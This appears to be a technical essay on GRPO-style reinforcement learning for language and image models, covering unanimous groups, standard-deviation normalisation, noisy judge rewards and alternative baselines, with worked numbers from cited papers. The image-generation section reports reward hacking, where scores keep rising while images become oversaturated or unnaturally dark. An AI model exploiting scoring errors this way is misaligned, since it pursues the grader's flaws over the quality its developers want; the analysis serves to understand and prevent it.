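The theorem also has a version for continuous rewards between 0 and 1, in which the program updates only on groups where at least two rewards differ by more than a threshold t. The average error is then the true mean reward minus the average group mean among the groups it keeps. This error is nonzero whenever the selection shifts that average, but its direction is certain only when the true mean is at most t/G or at least 1 − t/G. If the rewards are continuous and t is zero, ties have probability zero, so the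 program keeps every group and the average error is zero. A lumpy reward distribution produces ties even when t is zero.

### Whether the bias matters

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group mean is unbiased over all groups. Training averages over all groups, including those that contribute zero, so it is hard to see the conditional bias as a flaw in the method.

It is useful to ask what would happen if the program somehow knew the true pass rate and used it as the baseline, but still ignored unanimous groups. Its average update would be

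(1 − p(1 − p)^(G−1) − (1 − p)p^(G−1)) · ∇p

With groups of eight, the multiplier is 0.95 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.5, so "correcting" the baseline this way would slightly underweight hard prompts. The ordinary group mean gives a multiplier of 7/8 on both. In mixed groups the group mean misestimates p, but its error exactly compensates for the missing groups.

This argument applies when the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With that division, as in GRPO, small groups give hard prompts less weight than large groups would. Whether this needs correcting depends on whether hard prompts should get the extra weight that large groups give them.

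### History-aware weighting

Yang and colleagues' remedy, history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting, keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy over recent batches. If a group's mean reward is below C, the method treats the prompt as hard, enlarging the advantages of correct answers and shrinking those of wrong ones. If the mean is above C, it does the reverse. It multiplies each advantage by λ·exp(±|group mean − C|), where λ is a constant. With C = 0.5, λ = 1 and one correct answer in eight, the correct answer's advantage is multiplied by 1.45 and each wrong answer's by 0.69.

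For C = 0.5, λ = 1 and a prompt with p = 0.1, the reweighting brings GRPO's average advantages surprisingly close to their targets. The average for correct answers rises from 2.09 to 2.87, against a target of 3, and the average for wrong answers goes from −0.45 to −0.33, which matches its target. Under plain GRPO with groups of eight, an improvement at p = 0.1 has 1.25 times the weight of one at p = 0.5. The reweighting raises this ratio to 1.62, near the large-group ratio of 1.67, so in this example it restores most of the extra weight that hard prompts lose in small groups.

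The reweighting gives consistent but modest gains. Yang and colleagues trained three small models with groups of eight and averaged accuracy over five maths benchmarks. Adding the reweighting to GRPO raised the average from 46.5 to 48.7 for Qwen3-4B, from 49.6 to 52.5 for Qwen3-8B and from 25.7 to 27.1 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Five repeated runs on the 4B model gave similar gains. Doubling its group size to 16 without the reweighting raised the average to only about 47.0.

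It is less clear that correcting the bias produced these gains. The 4B result used λ = 1.3, where λ is a constant that multiplies every advantage. With λ = 1 the average was 47.4, so about 1.3 points of the 2.2-point gain depend on this constant. That is odd, because the runs used AdamW, an optimiser that largely cancels constant factors in the gradient. Plain GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.3 would be a useful control. Flipping the rewards on some hard prompts also shrank the gain to 0.6 points, so the method depends on a reliable checker. The comparisons with DAPO don't show how the reweighting interacts with the filtering of unanimous groups, because the listed settings turn filtering off for every method.

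### Replacing unanimous groups

*DAPO* introduced the most common remedy, dynamic sampling. This method draws a batch of prompts, samples a group of answers for each and discards every group whose answers all get the same reward. If too few groups remain, it draws more prompts and repeats until the batch is full. Each update uses the same number of groups with mixed rewards, however many prompts the model already answers correctly every time.

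Replacing uniform groups with mixed groups from other prompts hardly changes the relative weights of prompts. With eight answers per group, a prompt with p = 0.1 yields a mixed group 57 per cent of the time. Its average update over mixed groups is therefore 1/0.57 = 1.76 times its average over all groups, but it enters the batch only 0.57 times as often as a prompt whose groups are always mixed, so the two factors cancel. Refilling the batch then scales every prompt's expected update by the same factor, one over the overall share of mixed groups.

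Resampling the *same* prompt until its group is mixed has a different effect, because every prompt then enters every batch and nothing cancels the factor of 1.76. The factor rises as prompts get harder, from 1.01 at p = 0.5 to 2.97 at p = 0.05 and 12.9 at p = 0.01. For very hard prompts it approaches 1/(8p), so without division by σ the program in effect maximises the logarithm of the pass rate. Resampling also multiplies the number of groups generated by the same factor. Two programs that are both described as filtering unanimous groups can therefore have quite different objectives. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the variant labelled DAPO was the fastest on the hardest prompts and generated 3.5 times as many answers. It appears to have resampled the same prompts, in which case its speed partly reflects extra weight that *DAPO*'s own algorithm doesn't give them.

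The first calculation also shows that dynamic sampling can't bias training towards problems of middling difficulty, because the groups it discards were contributing nothing. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it does, since so many of the discarded groups come from hard and easy problems. The paper is right, however, that dynamic sampling doesn't extract more signal from hard prompts.

Fuller batches should reduce noise, and the original results suggest that this can help. *DAPO* reports results for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with groups of 16 and tested on the AIME 2024 maths competition. Dynamic sampling raised the score from 42 to 50, the largest gain among five successive changes to GRPO. It was the last change added, so the gain might have been different in another order, and eight points is only two or three problems on a 30-problem test. The paper reports little effect on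 total training time, because generation time depends mostly on the longest answers in each batch and the model needed fewer steps.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no such benefit. With groups of eight, dynamic sampling raised the training objective but not accuracy, and it required more sampling. The paper suggests that filtering may remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only inferior ones for comparison. But *DAPO*'s algorithm keeps or discards whole groups, so either the implementation was different or the explanation is wrong.

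### Giving unanimous groups a signal

Another option is to stop comparing answers with their own group. Nie and colleagues give every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, which amounts to doubling the reward and subtracting a fixed baseline. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, the update pushes down the probability of all eight.

That push has a useful average direction. The average of ∇ log π over wrong answers is −∇p/(1 − p). Multiplying by the advantage of −1 and by (1 − p)^G, the probability that the whole group fails, gives

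(1 − p)^(G−1) · ∇p = (1/G) · ∇(1 − (1 − p)^G)

The bracket on the right is the probability that at least one of G answers is correct. Making known failures less likely therefore tends to make a success more likely, provided the model has some chance of succeeding. If p is zero, the average push is zero and the individual updates are only noise.

Nie and colleagues' theorem implies that unanimous groups supply at most half of the average update with a fixed baseline, although they argue that methods with no update from these groups lose most of the available signal. The total average update is 2∇p. All-wrong groups supply (1 − p)^(G−1) · ∇p and all-correct groups supply p^(G−1) · ∇p, which add up to at most ∇p. The average update also has the same direction as Dr. GRPO's, so the fixed baseline changes the size and noise of the updates but not the objective.

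In their experiments with groups of four, the fixed reference reached 73.8 per cent on the maths test after 200 steps, compared with 28.4 per cent for GRPO's advantage and 25.5 per cent for the untrained model. (They label the comparison method Dr. GRPO, but it divides by the standard deviation.) With groups of eight, the fixed reference scored 85.8 per cent and the comparison method 81.7. The comparison method's log shows only four groups per step. If 69 per cent of groups are unanimous, nearly a quarter of such steps would contain no mixed group. The result for groups of four is a good reason to avoid tiny batches of tiny groups, but the four-point gap for groups of eight is a better guide to what the fixed reference might offer elsewhere. The fixed reference also made training less predictable, with final accuracy at group size four ranging from 64.6 to 90.1 per cent across seven runs.

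For scores from a judge model, a program can instead break exact ties by asking the judge to compare answers in pairs.

### Steering pass rates towards one half

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make lopsided groups more balanced. It justifies a target pass rate of 50 per cent with four criteria: the entropy of the reward, the chance that a group is mixed, the squared size of the RLOO advantages, and the number of pairs with one success and one failure. All four are highest at a pass rate of one half, but they are hardly independent, since the last two are both proportional to k(G − k) when k of a group's G answers are correct. They measure how much the rewards vary, not how much the model learns. The paper acknowledges this and describes the target as a property of the reward signal, not the best curriculum.

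Prefix Sampling reuses the model's own answers. If one or two of eight attempts succeed, it replays the opening of a successful attempt and lets the model continue from there. If six or seven succeed, it replays the opening of a failed one, so the model has to recover from a bad start. It adjusts the length of the replayed part according to recent pass rates and trains the model only on the newly written part.

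On maths problems, 26.8 per cent of the replayed groups were unanimous, compared with 51.3 per cent of ordinary groups in the baseline run. The clearest practical gain came in software engineering, where attempts are long and expensive. A 14-billion-parameter model matched the baseline's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, in about half the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so 1.55 times faster. The baseline already discarded unanimous groups, so these gains are in addition to any from filtering. The 14-billion-parameter model's best score improved less, from 27.4 to 29.5 per cent.

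An ablation on a 4-billion-parameter maths model suggests that easy prompts matter too. Training scores peaked after 211 steps in the baseline, 186 with replay on hard prompts only, and 110 with replay on both hard and easy prompts. With a fixed prefix of half the answer, they peaked after 131 steps, even though this produced more mixed groups than the adaptive version. Each variant seems to have had one training run, so small differences may not replicate. Prefix Sampling needs at least one success to replay, so it can't help with a prompt whose whole group fails.

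### Spending more answers on hard prompts

The group-size table is a reason to give hard prompts larger groups instead of using one size throughout. *Reinforce-Ada* adapts the number of samples to each prompt, and this can be combined with *DAPO*'s refilling. Unlike a fixed reference, extra sampling can find the first correct answer to a prompt. But at a pass rate of 1 per cent, it takes 299 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of a mixed group. If prompts that received more answers are also given more weight in the update, the extra sampling changes the objective as well as the noise.

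*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives hard prompts more weight by amplifying the advantages of the rare correct answers that dynamic sampling finds on them. But a rare correct answer may be a lucky guess, a problem that *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) examines. If a model can only guess among 20 possible answers, its pass rate is 5 per cent, and a lone correct guess in a group of eight already gets an advantage of +2.65. Amplifying that advantage would further reinforce whatever reasoning preceded the guess.

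## Nearly tied scores and the amplification of noise

Suppose a judge model scores four answers to the same prompt at 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71. The mean is 0.7025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0043, so GRPO gives the last answer an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Three failures scored 0 and one pass scored 1 would get the same advantages. Dividing those pass/fail scores by 100 and adding 0.70 gives the judge's scores, but subtracting the mean removes the 0.70, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 100.

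*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The better answer gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether the rewards differ by 0.001 or by 1.

Pass-or-fail rewards can't produce such small standard deviations. In a group of eight with both passes and failures, σ is between 0.33 and 0.5. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that dividing by σ at that group size is within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. In mixed groups of up to 16, σ is still at least 0.24.

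Graded rewards have no such minimum. Li, Jiang and colleagues train models to recommend films, and one reward they consider is the share of people replying to a request who named the film. Suppose 40 people replied and only one of eight sampled lists contains a film that any of them named. That list's advantage is +2.65 whether one person named the film, for a reward of 1/40, or all 40 did, for a reward of 1.

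### Quality plus error

A gap of 0.01 may be a real difference in quality or an accident of scoring. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, model the reward of answer i as

rᵢ = fᵢ + εᵢ

where fᵢ is the answer's true quality and εᵢ is an error with variance τ². If the errors are independent of quality, the variance of the rewards is about Var(f) + τ², and error makes up a share τ²/(Var(f) + τ²) of it.

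Dividing by σ doesn't change the share of a group's reward spread that comes from error but, as with pass-or-fail rewards, it changes how much each group counts. Groups with widely spread rewards would otherwise dominate the update. The division gives every group with any spread the same total squared advantage, even if nearly all of that spread is error.

Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 on each of two prompts. True quality has a standard deviation of 0.20 on prompt A and only 0.01 on prompt B.

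| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from quality | 0.0400 | 0.0001 | 0.0401 |
| Variance from error | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| Error share without division | 1% | 80% | 2% |
| Error share with division | 1% | 80% | 40% |

Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. The claim about noisy rewards follows from the model, but the claim about reliable rewards needs a qualification. When scores are reliable, giving every group equal weight is safe but not always useful. It is useful if the narrow spread is an artefact of the scale, for example if a judge scores every poem between 0.6 and 0.7 but uses the whole range for summaries. If the poems really are almost equally good, much of the update goes to tiny improvements.

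It also matters whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors push different answers up each time, so they largely cancel over many updates and mainly make training noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on this noise. With K rollouts, the mean squared error of a prompt's divided gradient is at least

(1/K) · (noise variance / reward variance) · E‖∇ log π‖²

For a given amount of noise, halving the reward variance doubles the bound. In the signal-plus-noise model, though, the reward variance includes the noise variance, so the ratio of noise variance to reward variance can't exceed 1. It reaches 1 when all the answers are equally good.

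Systematic errors don't cancel across prompts. If a judge slightly prefers dark images, it will keep scoring darker images higher. When the images are otherwise equally good, the division gives this preference full weight, and the model learns to make dark images.

### Experiments on chat, maths and control

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the division on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and eight answers per prompt. The rewards were dense, noisy quality scores from a model that predicts human preferences. The team compared results with and without the division, using the quality score alone and two versions that multiply it by a measure of diversity. Each pair below gives the figure with the division first.

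| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × new wording | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × new meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Dropping the division gave better results in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was Arena-Hard, where the score fell by 0.9 points, within the uncertainty of around three or four points in each direction. Removing the division also changes the size of the advantages relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which could account for some of the gain.

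The division made almost no difference on competition maths with pass-or-fail rewards. For Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 23.4 per cent with it and 23.5 without it, and pass@128 was 53.4 in both cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the absence of noise in the rewards. The narrow range of σ for pass-or-fail groups would also explain the result, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller comparison. A 1-billion-parameter model trained without either the division or the length normalisation scored 52.9 and 54.4 per cent on grade-school maths in two runs, against 52.6 with the standard method.

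*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* also reports faster improvement without dividing by the group's standard deviation when a judge grades open-ended answers. In its example, one group has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, but after the division both have advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and measured success by the training reward, so the faster rise in the judge's scores does not show that the answers were better.

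Finely graded rewards don't always cause trouble. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared GRPO with and without the division on simulated control tasks, where the total reward can take any value. The mean scores were within 0.003 of each other at every batch size, except in one setting of a pendulum task, where the version with the division fell behind. The paper attributes this to the division giving starting positions whose rewards barely vary as much weight as those with the most to learn. This weighting can hurt even if the rewards contain no scoring error.

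### Illusory advantages in image generation

Nearly tied scores are common when a reward model grades images, because images from the same prompt often look alike. In *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment*, Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the group's standard deviation is 0.0008, so an image that scores 0.0008 above the mean gets an advantage of +1. They call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the images get worse.

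In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same term. When they trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on scores from the reward model HPSv2, its images became oversaturated. When they used another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark. These changes seem to come from systematic scoring errors, since random errors would not keep pushing the images in one direction.

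Wang and colleagues derive that the gradient is proportional to 1/σ, which overstates the problem. The formula contains a factor of 1/σ, but the differences between the rewards and their mean shrink along with σ. The advantages therefore don't grow as scores converge, but they don't shrink either, which is the actual problem.

Their remedy is to compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. On their benchmark of how well images match prompts, this raised the score to 69.5, compared with 63.6 for training on UnifiedReward and 61.3 before training. They argue that win rates help partly because they spread the rewards out. But GRPO divides by the spread anyway, and a win rate, like a rank, doesn't show how close a contest was. The remedy should help to the extent that the judge picks winners more reliably than it scores single images. The experiment also changed the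 judge to UnifiedReward-Think, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from comparing in pairs.

Wang and colleagues also argue that shrinking or clipping the advantages isn't enough, since training would still reinforce unreliable increases in score. This is true of systematic errors, because shrinking an advantage makes the update smaller without correcting its direction. But shrinking only the advantages in nearly tied groups gives groups with real differences in quality more influence on the update.

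Shao and colleagues instead add a term for the absolute score. Leaving aside an extra weight for each step of image generation, their advantage for an image with score Q is

((1 + kσ)Q − μ)/σ = (Q − μ)/σ + kQ

where k is a constant. The first term on the right is GRPO's ordinary advantage, so the remedy doesn't remove the illusory part. On average, the second term adds k times the gradient of the mean score, which is what training without the division would follow. The remedy is thus a blend of updates with and without the division, and groups with larger differences count for more than under GRPO alone.

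The blend reduced the damage in one test. Shao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 to render text correctly, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. Ordinary training raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.93, but the score from ImageReward, a preference model not used in training, fell from 0.87 to 0.58. With the blend, text accuracy was 0.94 and the ImageReward score was 0.86.

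### Overconfidence about chance events

Dividing by σ can also create a bias that isn't in the rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability p̂ that an event would happen. The reward was log p̂ if it happened and log(1 − p̂) if it didn't. The expected reward is highest when p̂ equals the true probability p, so a model that maximises it should be well calibrated. For example, about 70 per cent of the events it rates at 70 per cent should happen.

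All the answers in a group face the same outcome, and the spread of their rewards depends on what that outcome is. Write μ₁ and σ₁ for the mean and standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ for the same quantities when it doesn't. In a large group, GRPO's average advantage for a prediction p̂ is approximately

p · (log p̂ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (log(1 − p̂) − μ₀)/σ₀

Without σ₁ and σ₀, this would be the true advantage. With them, the outcome that produces the smaller spread gets too much weight.

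Consider an event with a true probability of 0.7. Four of the model's eight answers say 0.70 and the other four say 0.71. The answers of 0.71 score 0.014 higher than the others if the event happens and 0.034 lower if it doesn't. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, these gaps almost cancel, leaving a slight, correct preference for 0.70. After the division, however, an answer of 0.71 gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so the program pushes the model towards 0.71.

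The push would continue even if the answers were split between 0.90 and 0.91, because the higher one would still get +1 in 70 per cent of cases and −1 in the rest. For predictions that are close together, the average push is proportional to 2p − 1, whatever the model currently predicts, so it is upward when the event is more likely than not and downward when it is less likely. The same argument applies to any reward that favours higher predictions when the event happens and lower ones when it doesn't. That fits a calculation by Bereket and Leskovec, who found a similar bias with the Brier score, which penalises the squared error of the prediction.

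They first tested this on a minimal model that chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each of 20 event categories. GRPO drove the predictions to 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and to 0.01 for every category below it. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells, using results from a laboratory screen. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

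| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which side of 50 per cent a prediction falls, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would miss the problem. For the gene data, Bereket and Leskovec evaluated every method at the training step that was best for the other three, although GRPO's validation reward had started to fall much earlier. Stopping GRPO sooner would probably have given a smaller error. The two experiments are still the clearest evidence in this section against dividing by σ, because the derivation predicts the direction of the failure and removing σ fixes it in both.

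*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* gives another example of the division changing the outcome of training. With a bonus for diverse answers, it shifted the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19. Language models with 9 billion parameters finished within 0.01 of the values the paper had calculated.

### A standard deviation for the whole batch

A compromise is to subtract the mean of the group but divide by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the batch:

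Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ_group) / σ_batch

As in batch-level normalisation, the shared divisor leaves the groups' relative weights unchanged. *TRiMS* (2026), which uses this formula to train models to reason more briefly, explains this using the sum of squared advantages in each group. Under GRPO, that sum is G for every mixed group. With the batch-wide divisor, it is G · σ_group²/σ_batch², so a nearly tied group has very little influence.

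Liu and colleagues tested two changes to the divisor on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used two datasets of 5,000 problems each. The easy one came from grade-school maths and the lowest level of a competition collection, and the hard one came from a more advanced collection, sampled to favour harder problems. They measured accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues started from batch-level normalisation and removed the division by σ. This made training more stable and effective on the easy data but made little difference on the hard data, where rewards stayed more varied. They attribute the result to groups in which nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong, which makes σ extremely small. But in groups of eight, the size they used, σ can't fall below 0.33 if the group contains both right and wrong answers.

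The standard deviation of a whole batch can fall much further. If 99 per cent of the answers in a batch are correct, σ_batch is about 0.10, and batch-level normalisation gives each wrong answer an advantage of nearly −10. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation, not in the divisor GRPO uses.

In the other experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the group mean and compared dividing by the group's σ with dividing by the batch's. They report "a clear advantage" for the batch's σ, but they present the results as accuracy curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state. They attribute the advantage to smaller gradients. A batch's variance is the average variance within its groups plus the variance of the group means, so σ_batch does tend to be larger than σ_group. However, optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel constant factors in the gradient, so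 the change in the groups' relative weights may matter more.

Results from film, book and music recommendation are less favourable to the batch-wide divisor. Li, Jiang and colleagues compared dividing by the group's σ with dividing by the batch's σ in ten combinations of model and dataset. The reward was 1 for each recommended title that a particular person had named and 0 otherwise. The group's σ gave the better test score in six combinations and the batch's σ in four. Most differences were below 0.6 percentage points, and the largest, 1.2 points, favoured the group's σ.

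Li, Jiang and colleagues' experiments with the fractional reward, the share of people who named a title, are more relevant to near ties. One run that divided by the group's σ diverged. After about 850 steps, the KL divergence between the model and its starting point had risen from 0.6 to 47. But that run did not control the length of the lists. With length control, a different model trained normally, and dividing by the group's σ helped. They conclude that amplifying single votes is a worst case, not the typical outcome.

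### What each remedy gives up

The table compares four divisors on a batch of two groups, one with scores of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 and the other with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Each figure is the advantage of the best answer in its group.

| Divisor | Best answer, nearly tied group | Best answer, pass-or-fail group | Nearly tied group, all rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group σ (GRPO) | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
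| None | +0.0075 | +0.75 | +0.075 |
| Group σ, but at least 0.05 | +0.15 | +1.73 | +1.50 |
| Batch σ | +0.02 | +1.97 | +0.02 |

Changing the divisor does not change the order of the answers within a group. If the score of 0.71 is a mistake, training still makes that answer more likely, and the remedies only reduce the size of the increase.

Dropping the division is the simplest remedy and has the best experimental support for noisy graded rewards. It also removes the bias towards overconfidence. However, it makes training sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If a developer moves from a 0–1 scale to a 0–10 scale, a penalty for drifting from the reference model counts for a tenth as much unless the developer adjusts it. If a training set mixes tasks with different scales, those with the widest spread of rewards dominate training.

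A floor on the divisor keeps GRPO's behaviour for groups with a clear spread and limits the amplification of near ties. Many programs add a tiny constant such as 0.0001 to σ, but that mainly prevents division by zero. At σ = 0.0008, it reduces the advantages by only 11 per cent. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, used a much higher floor of 0.05 to train a 30-billion-parameter model on English and eight Indian languages. On the instruction-following tasks in Indian languages, 44 per cent of all groups fell below the floor, as did 39 per cent of the groups with any spread. Near ties were therefore a large part of the training data. Besides the floor, the run differed from its comparison run in tasks, rewards and group size, so it doesn't show whether the floor improved the model.

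The floor is hard to choose. A sensible value would be close to the typical size of the scoring error, which developers would have to measure, for example by scoring the same answers several times. The right value also depends on the reward scale. In the table, multiplying the rewards by ten raises the nearly tied group's standard deviation to 0.043, just under the floor, and most of the amplification returns.

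A floor is less effective against the overconfidence problem. If predictions cluster around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the rewards' standard deviation is about 0.07 when the event happens and 0.17 when it doesn't. Both are above a floor of 0.05, so the bias remains. It disappears only when the predictions are so close together that both standard deviations fall below the floor. A batch-wide divisor should avoid most of the bias, because the divisor is the same whether or not a group's event happened.

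With a batch-wide divisor, multiplying every reward by the same number has no effect, but the size of an answer's advantage depends on the other prompts in the batch. The divisor also doesn't put different tasks on a common scale. Suppose half of a batch has rewards from 0 to 100, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 30 within each group, and the other half has rewards from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The batch's standard deviation is then about 33. Typical advantages are around 0.9 on the first task and 0.009 on the second, so the second task has almost no influence on the policy update. A separate standard deviation for each task would avoid this if each batch contains enough prompts from every task to estimate it.

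## Means, medians and ranks when rewards form several clusters

The example group of eight answers, with rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, has a mean reward of 0.625, which none of the answers received. An answer that scores 1 has an advantage of +0.375 before any division. If the best answer had scored 10 instead of 3, the mean would have been 1.5 and the same answer's advantage would have been −0.5.

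Such a reversal requires some answers with intermediate rewards, so it can't happen when rewards are pass-or-fail. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, its mean reward lies strictly between 0 and 1, so every correct answer gets a positive advantage and every wrong one a negative advantage.

Some of this dependence on the other answers is correct. To raise the average reward, training has to move probability from answers below the average to answers above it. If the policy earns 1.5 on average, an answer that scores 1 should become less common.

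The rest is sampling noise. Suppose the policy's answers score 0 five eighths of the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 3 one eighth of the time. The true mean is 0.625, so an answer that scores 1 should get an advantage of +0.375. In groups of eight, its advantage is negative 12 per cent of the time and zero another 8 per cent. Its average advantage over all groups is +0.33, which is the correct value times the usual harmless factor of 7/8. The reversals therefore make training noisier without changing the objective.

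### A floor under the baseline

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to reversals in the other direction, where a failed answer gets a positive advantage because the rest of its group did even worse. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. The model rated each answer −2, −1, 1 or 2, a scale they chose after a finer one gave weaker results. The reward was 1 if the correct answer was rated at least 3 points higher and 0.5 if it was rated 1 or 2 points higher. It was −1 if the ratings were equal or the incorrect answer was rated slightly higher, and −2 if the incorrect answer was rated much higher.

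In one example, the model preferred the incorrect answer and earned −1. The group mean was −1.125, so the wrong answer received an advantage of +0.125. In a batch from early in training, 18 per cent of the rollouts failed but still had positive advantages.

Their remedy replaces the group mean with

b = max(c, group mean)

where c is the lowest reward that counts as correct, here 0. While a group's mean is below zero, every failure gets a negative advantage. Once the mean is above zero, the method is the same as subtracting the group mean.

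This guarantee covers the sign of each advantage, but not how an answer's probability changes over many updates. Suppose every answer to a prompt fails, and half score −1 while the other half score −2. With a baseline of 0, the program pushes every answer's probability down, twice as hard for those that score −2. But probabilities must sum to one, so they can't all fall. On average, the −1 answers gain the probability that the −2 answers lose, just as they would with a baseline of −1.5. A developer who doesn't want training to favour small mistakes over large ones would have to give both the same reward.

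Garg and colleagues also argue that the group mean falls below the true mean about half the time, which inflates every advantage in the group. That figure depends on group means following a bell curve. On a pass-or-fail prompt, the mean of eight answers is too low 66 per cent of the time when the pass rate is 5 per cent, and 34 per cent of the time when it is 95 per cent. In their own measurements, on 80 tasks with 128 rollouts each, the share was near one half.

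The table compares the group-mean baseline with the clipped baseline. The first pair of figures in each row is average accuracy over 16 attempts, and the second is the share of questions with at least one success in 16.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average accuracy | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 → 65.5 | 87.8 → 87.2 |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2 → 61.7 | 88.8 → 90.1 |
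| Maths | Maths | 63.0 → 61.5 | 89.3 → 88.4 |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0 → 47.2 | 83.4 → 83.9 |

The clipped baseline became less accurate on the kind of task it was trained on and more accurate on the other kind. Garg and colleagues take this as evidence that smaller positive advantages reduce overfitting. The pattern is consistent, but the test sets had only 196 coding questions and 157 maths questions, so the gain from 88.8 to 90.1 amounts to about two questions. Ruling out chance for such small differences would require repeated runs.

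The clipped baseline also learned hard coding questions more slowly, possibly because the program discarded groups whose answers all earned the same reward. Midway through training, it had at least one success on 75.6 per cent of these questions, compared with 87.0 per cent for the group mean, though the two ended within a point of each other. With the group mean as baseline, the discarded groups would have produced no update anyway. With a fixed baseline, discarding them removes the update from groups in which every answer fails equally badly.

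Suppose 5 per cent of answers to a hard prompt score 1 and the rest score −1. In groups of eight, with the group mean as the baseline, the average advantage of a correct answer is 1.75 higher than that of a wrong one. The gap falls to about 1.3 when the baseline is clipped and some groups are discarded, so the prompt produces a weaker policy update.

### Comparing answers of the same type

When clusters come from different strategies, the program can give each strategy its own baseline. This is the approach of *Stratified GRPO*, in which Zhu and colleagues sort a search agent's answers by the number of searches it made. Write μ for the mean reward of the whole group and μₛ for the mean reward of answers of type s. The ordinary advantage of an answer of that type splits into two parts:

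rᵢ − μ = (rᵢ − μₛ) + (μₛ − μ)

The first bracket compares the answer with others of its type, and the second compares its type with the group. Zhu and colleagues call the second term "cross-stratum bias". They remove it, then divide by the standard deviation within each type. Before that division, removing the second term lowers the variance of the advantages by exactly the variance of the type means, weighted by the number of answers of each type.

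"Bias" is a misleading name for a quantity that tells the model which strategy works better. Let pₛ be the probability that the policy produces type s and mₛ the expected reward of that type. The average reward is J = Σ pₛmₛ, and its gradient is

∇J = Σ pₛ∇mₛ + Σ mₛ∇pₛ

The first sum improves the answers within each type, and the second shifts probability towards the better types. Zhu and colleagues prove that their stratified update equals Σ (pₛ/σₛ)∇mₛ on average, which has no term like the second sum. Suppose four answers in a group used one search and were correct, while four used none and were wrong. GRPO gives the correct answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Stratification gives all eight an advantage of zero because the rewards within each type are equal, so the model learns nothing from a group in which searching clearly did better.

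In practice, Zhu and colleagues blend the stratified advantage with GRPO's because types with few answers give noisy estimates, but the blend also restores the comparison between types. They trained two versions of the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 and averaged exact-match accuracy over seven question-answering tests.

| Starting model | GRPO | Stratified only | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.3 | 36.7 | 41.6 |
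| Instruction-tuned | 29.2 | 39.9 | 40.5 |

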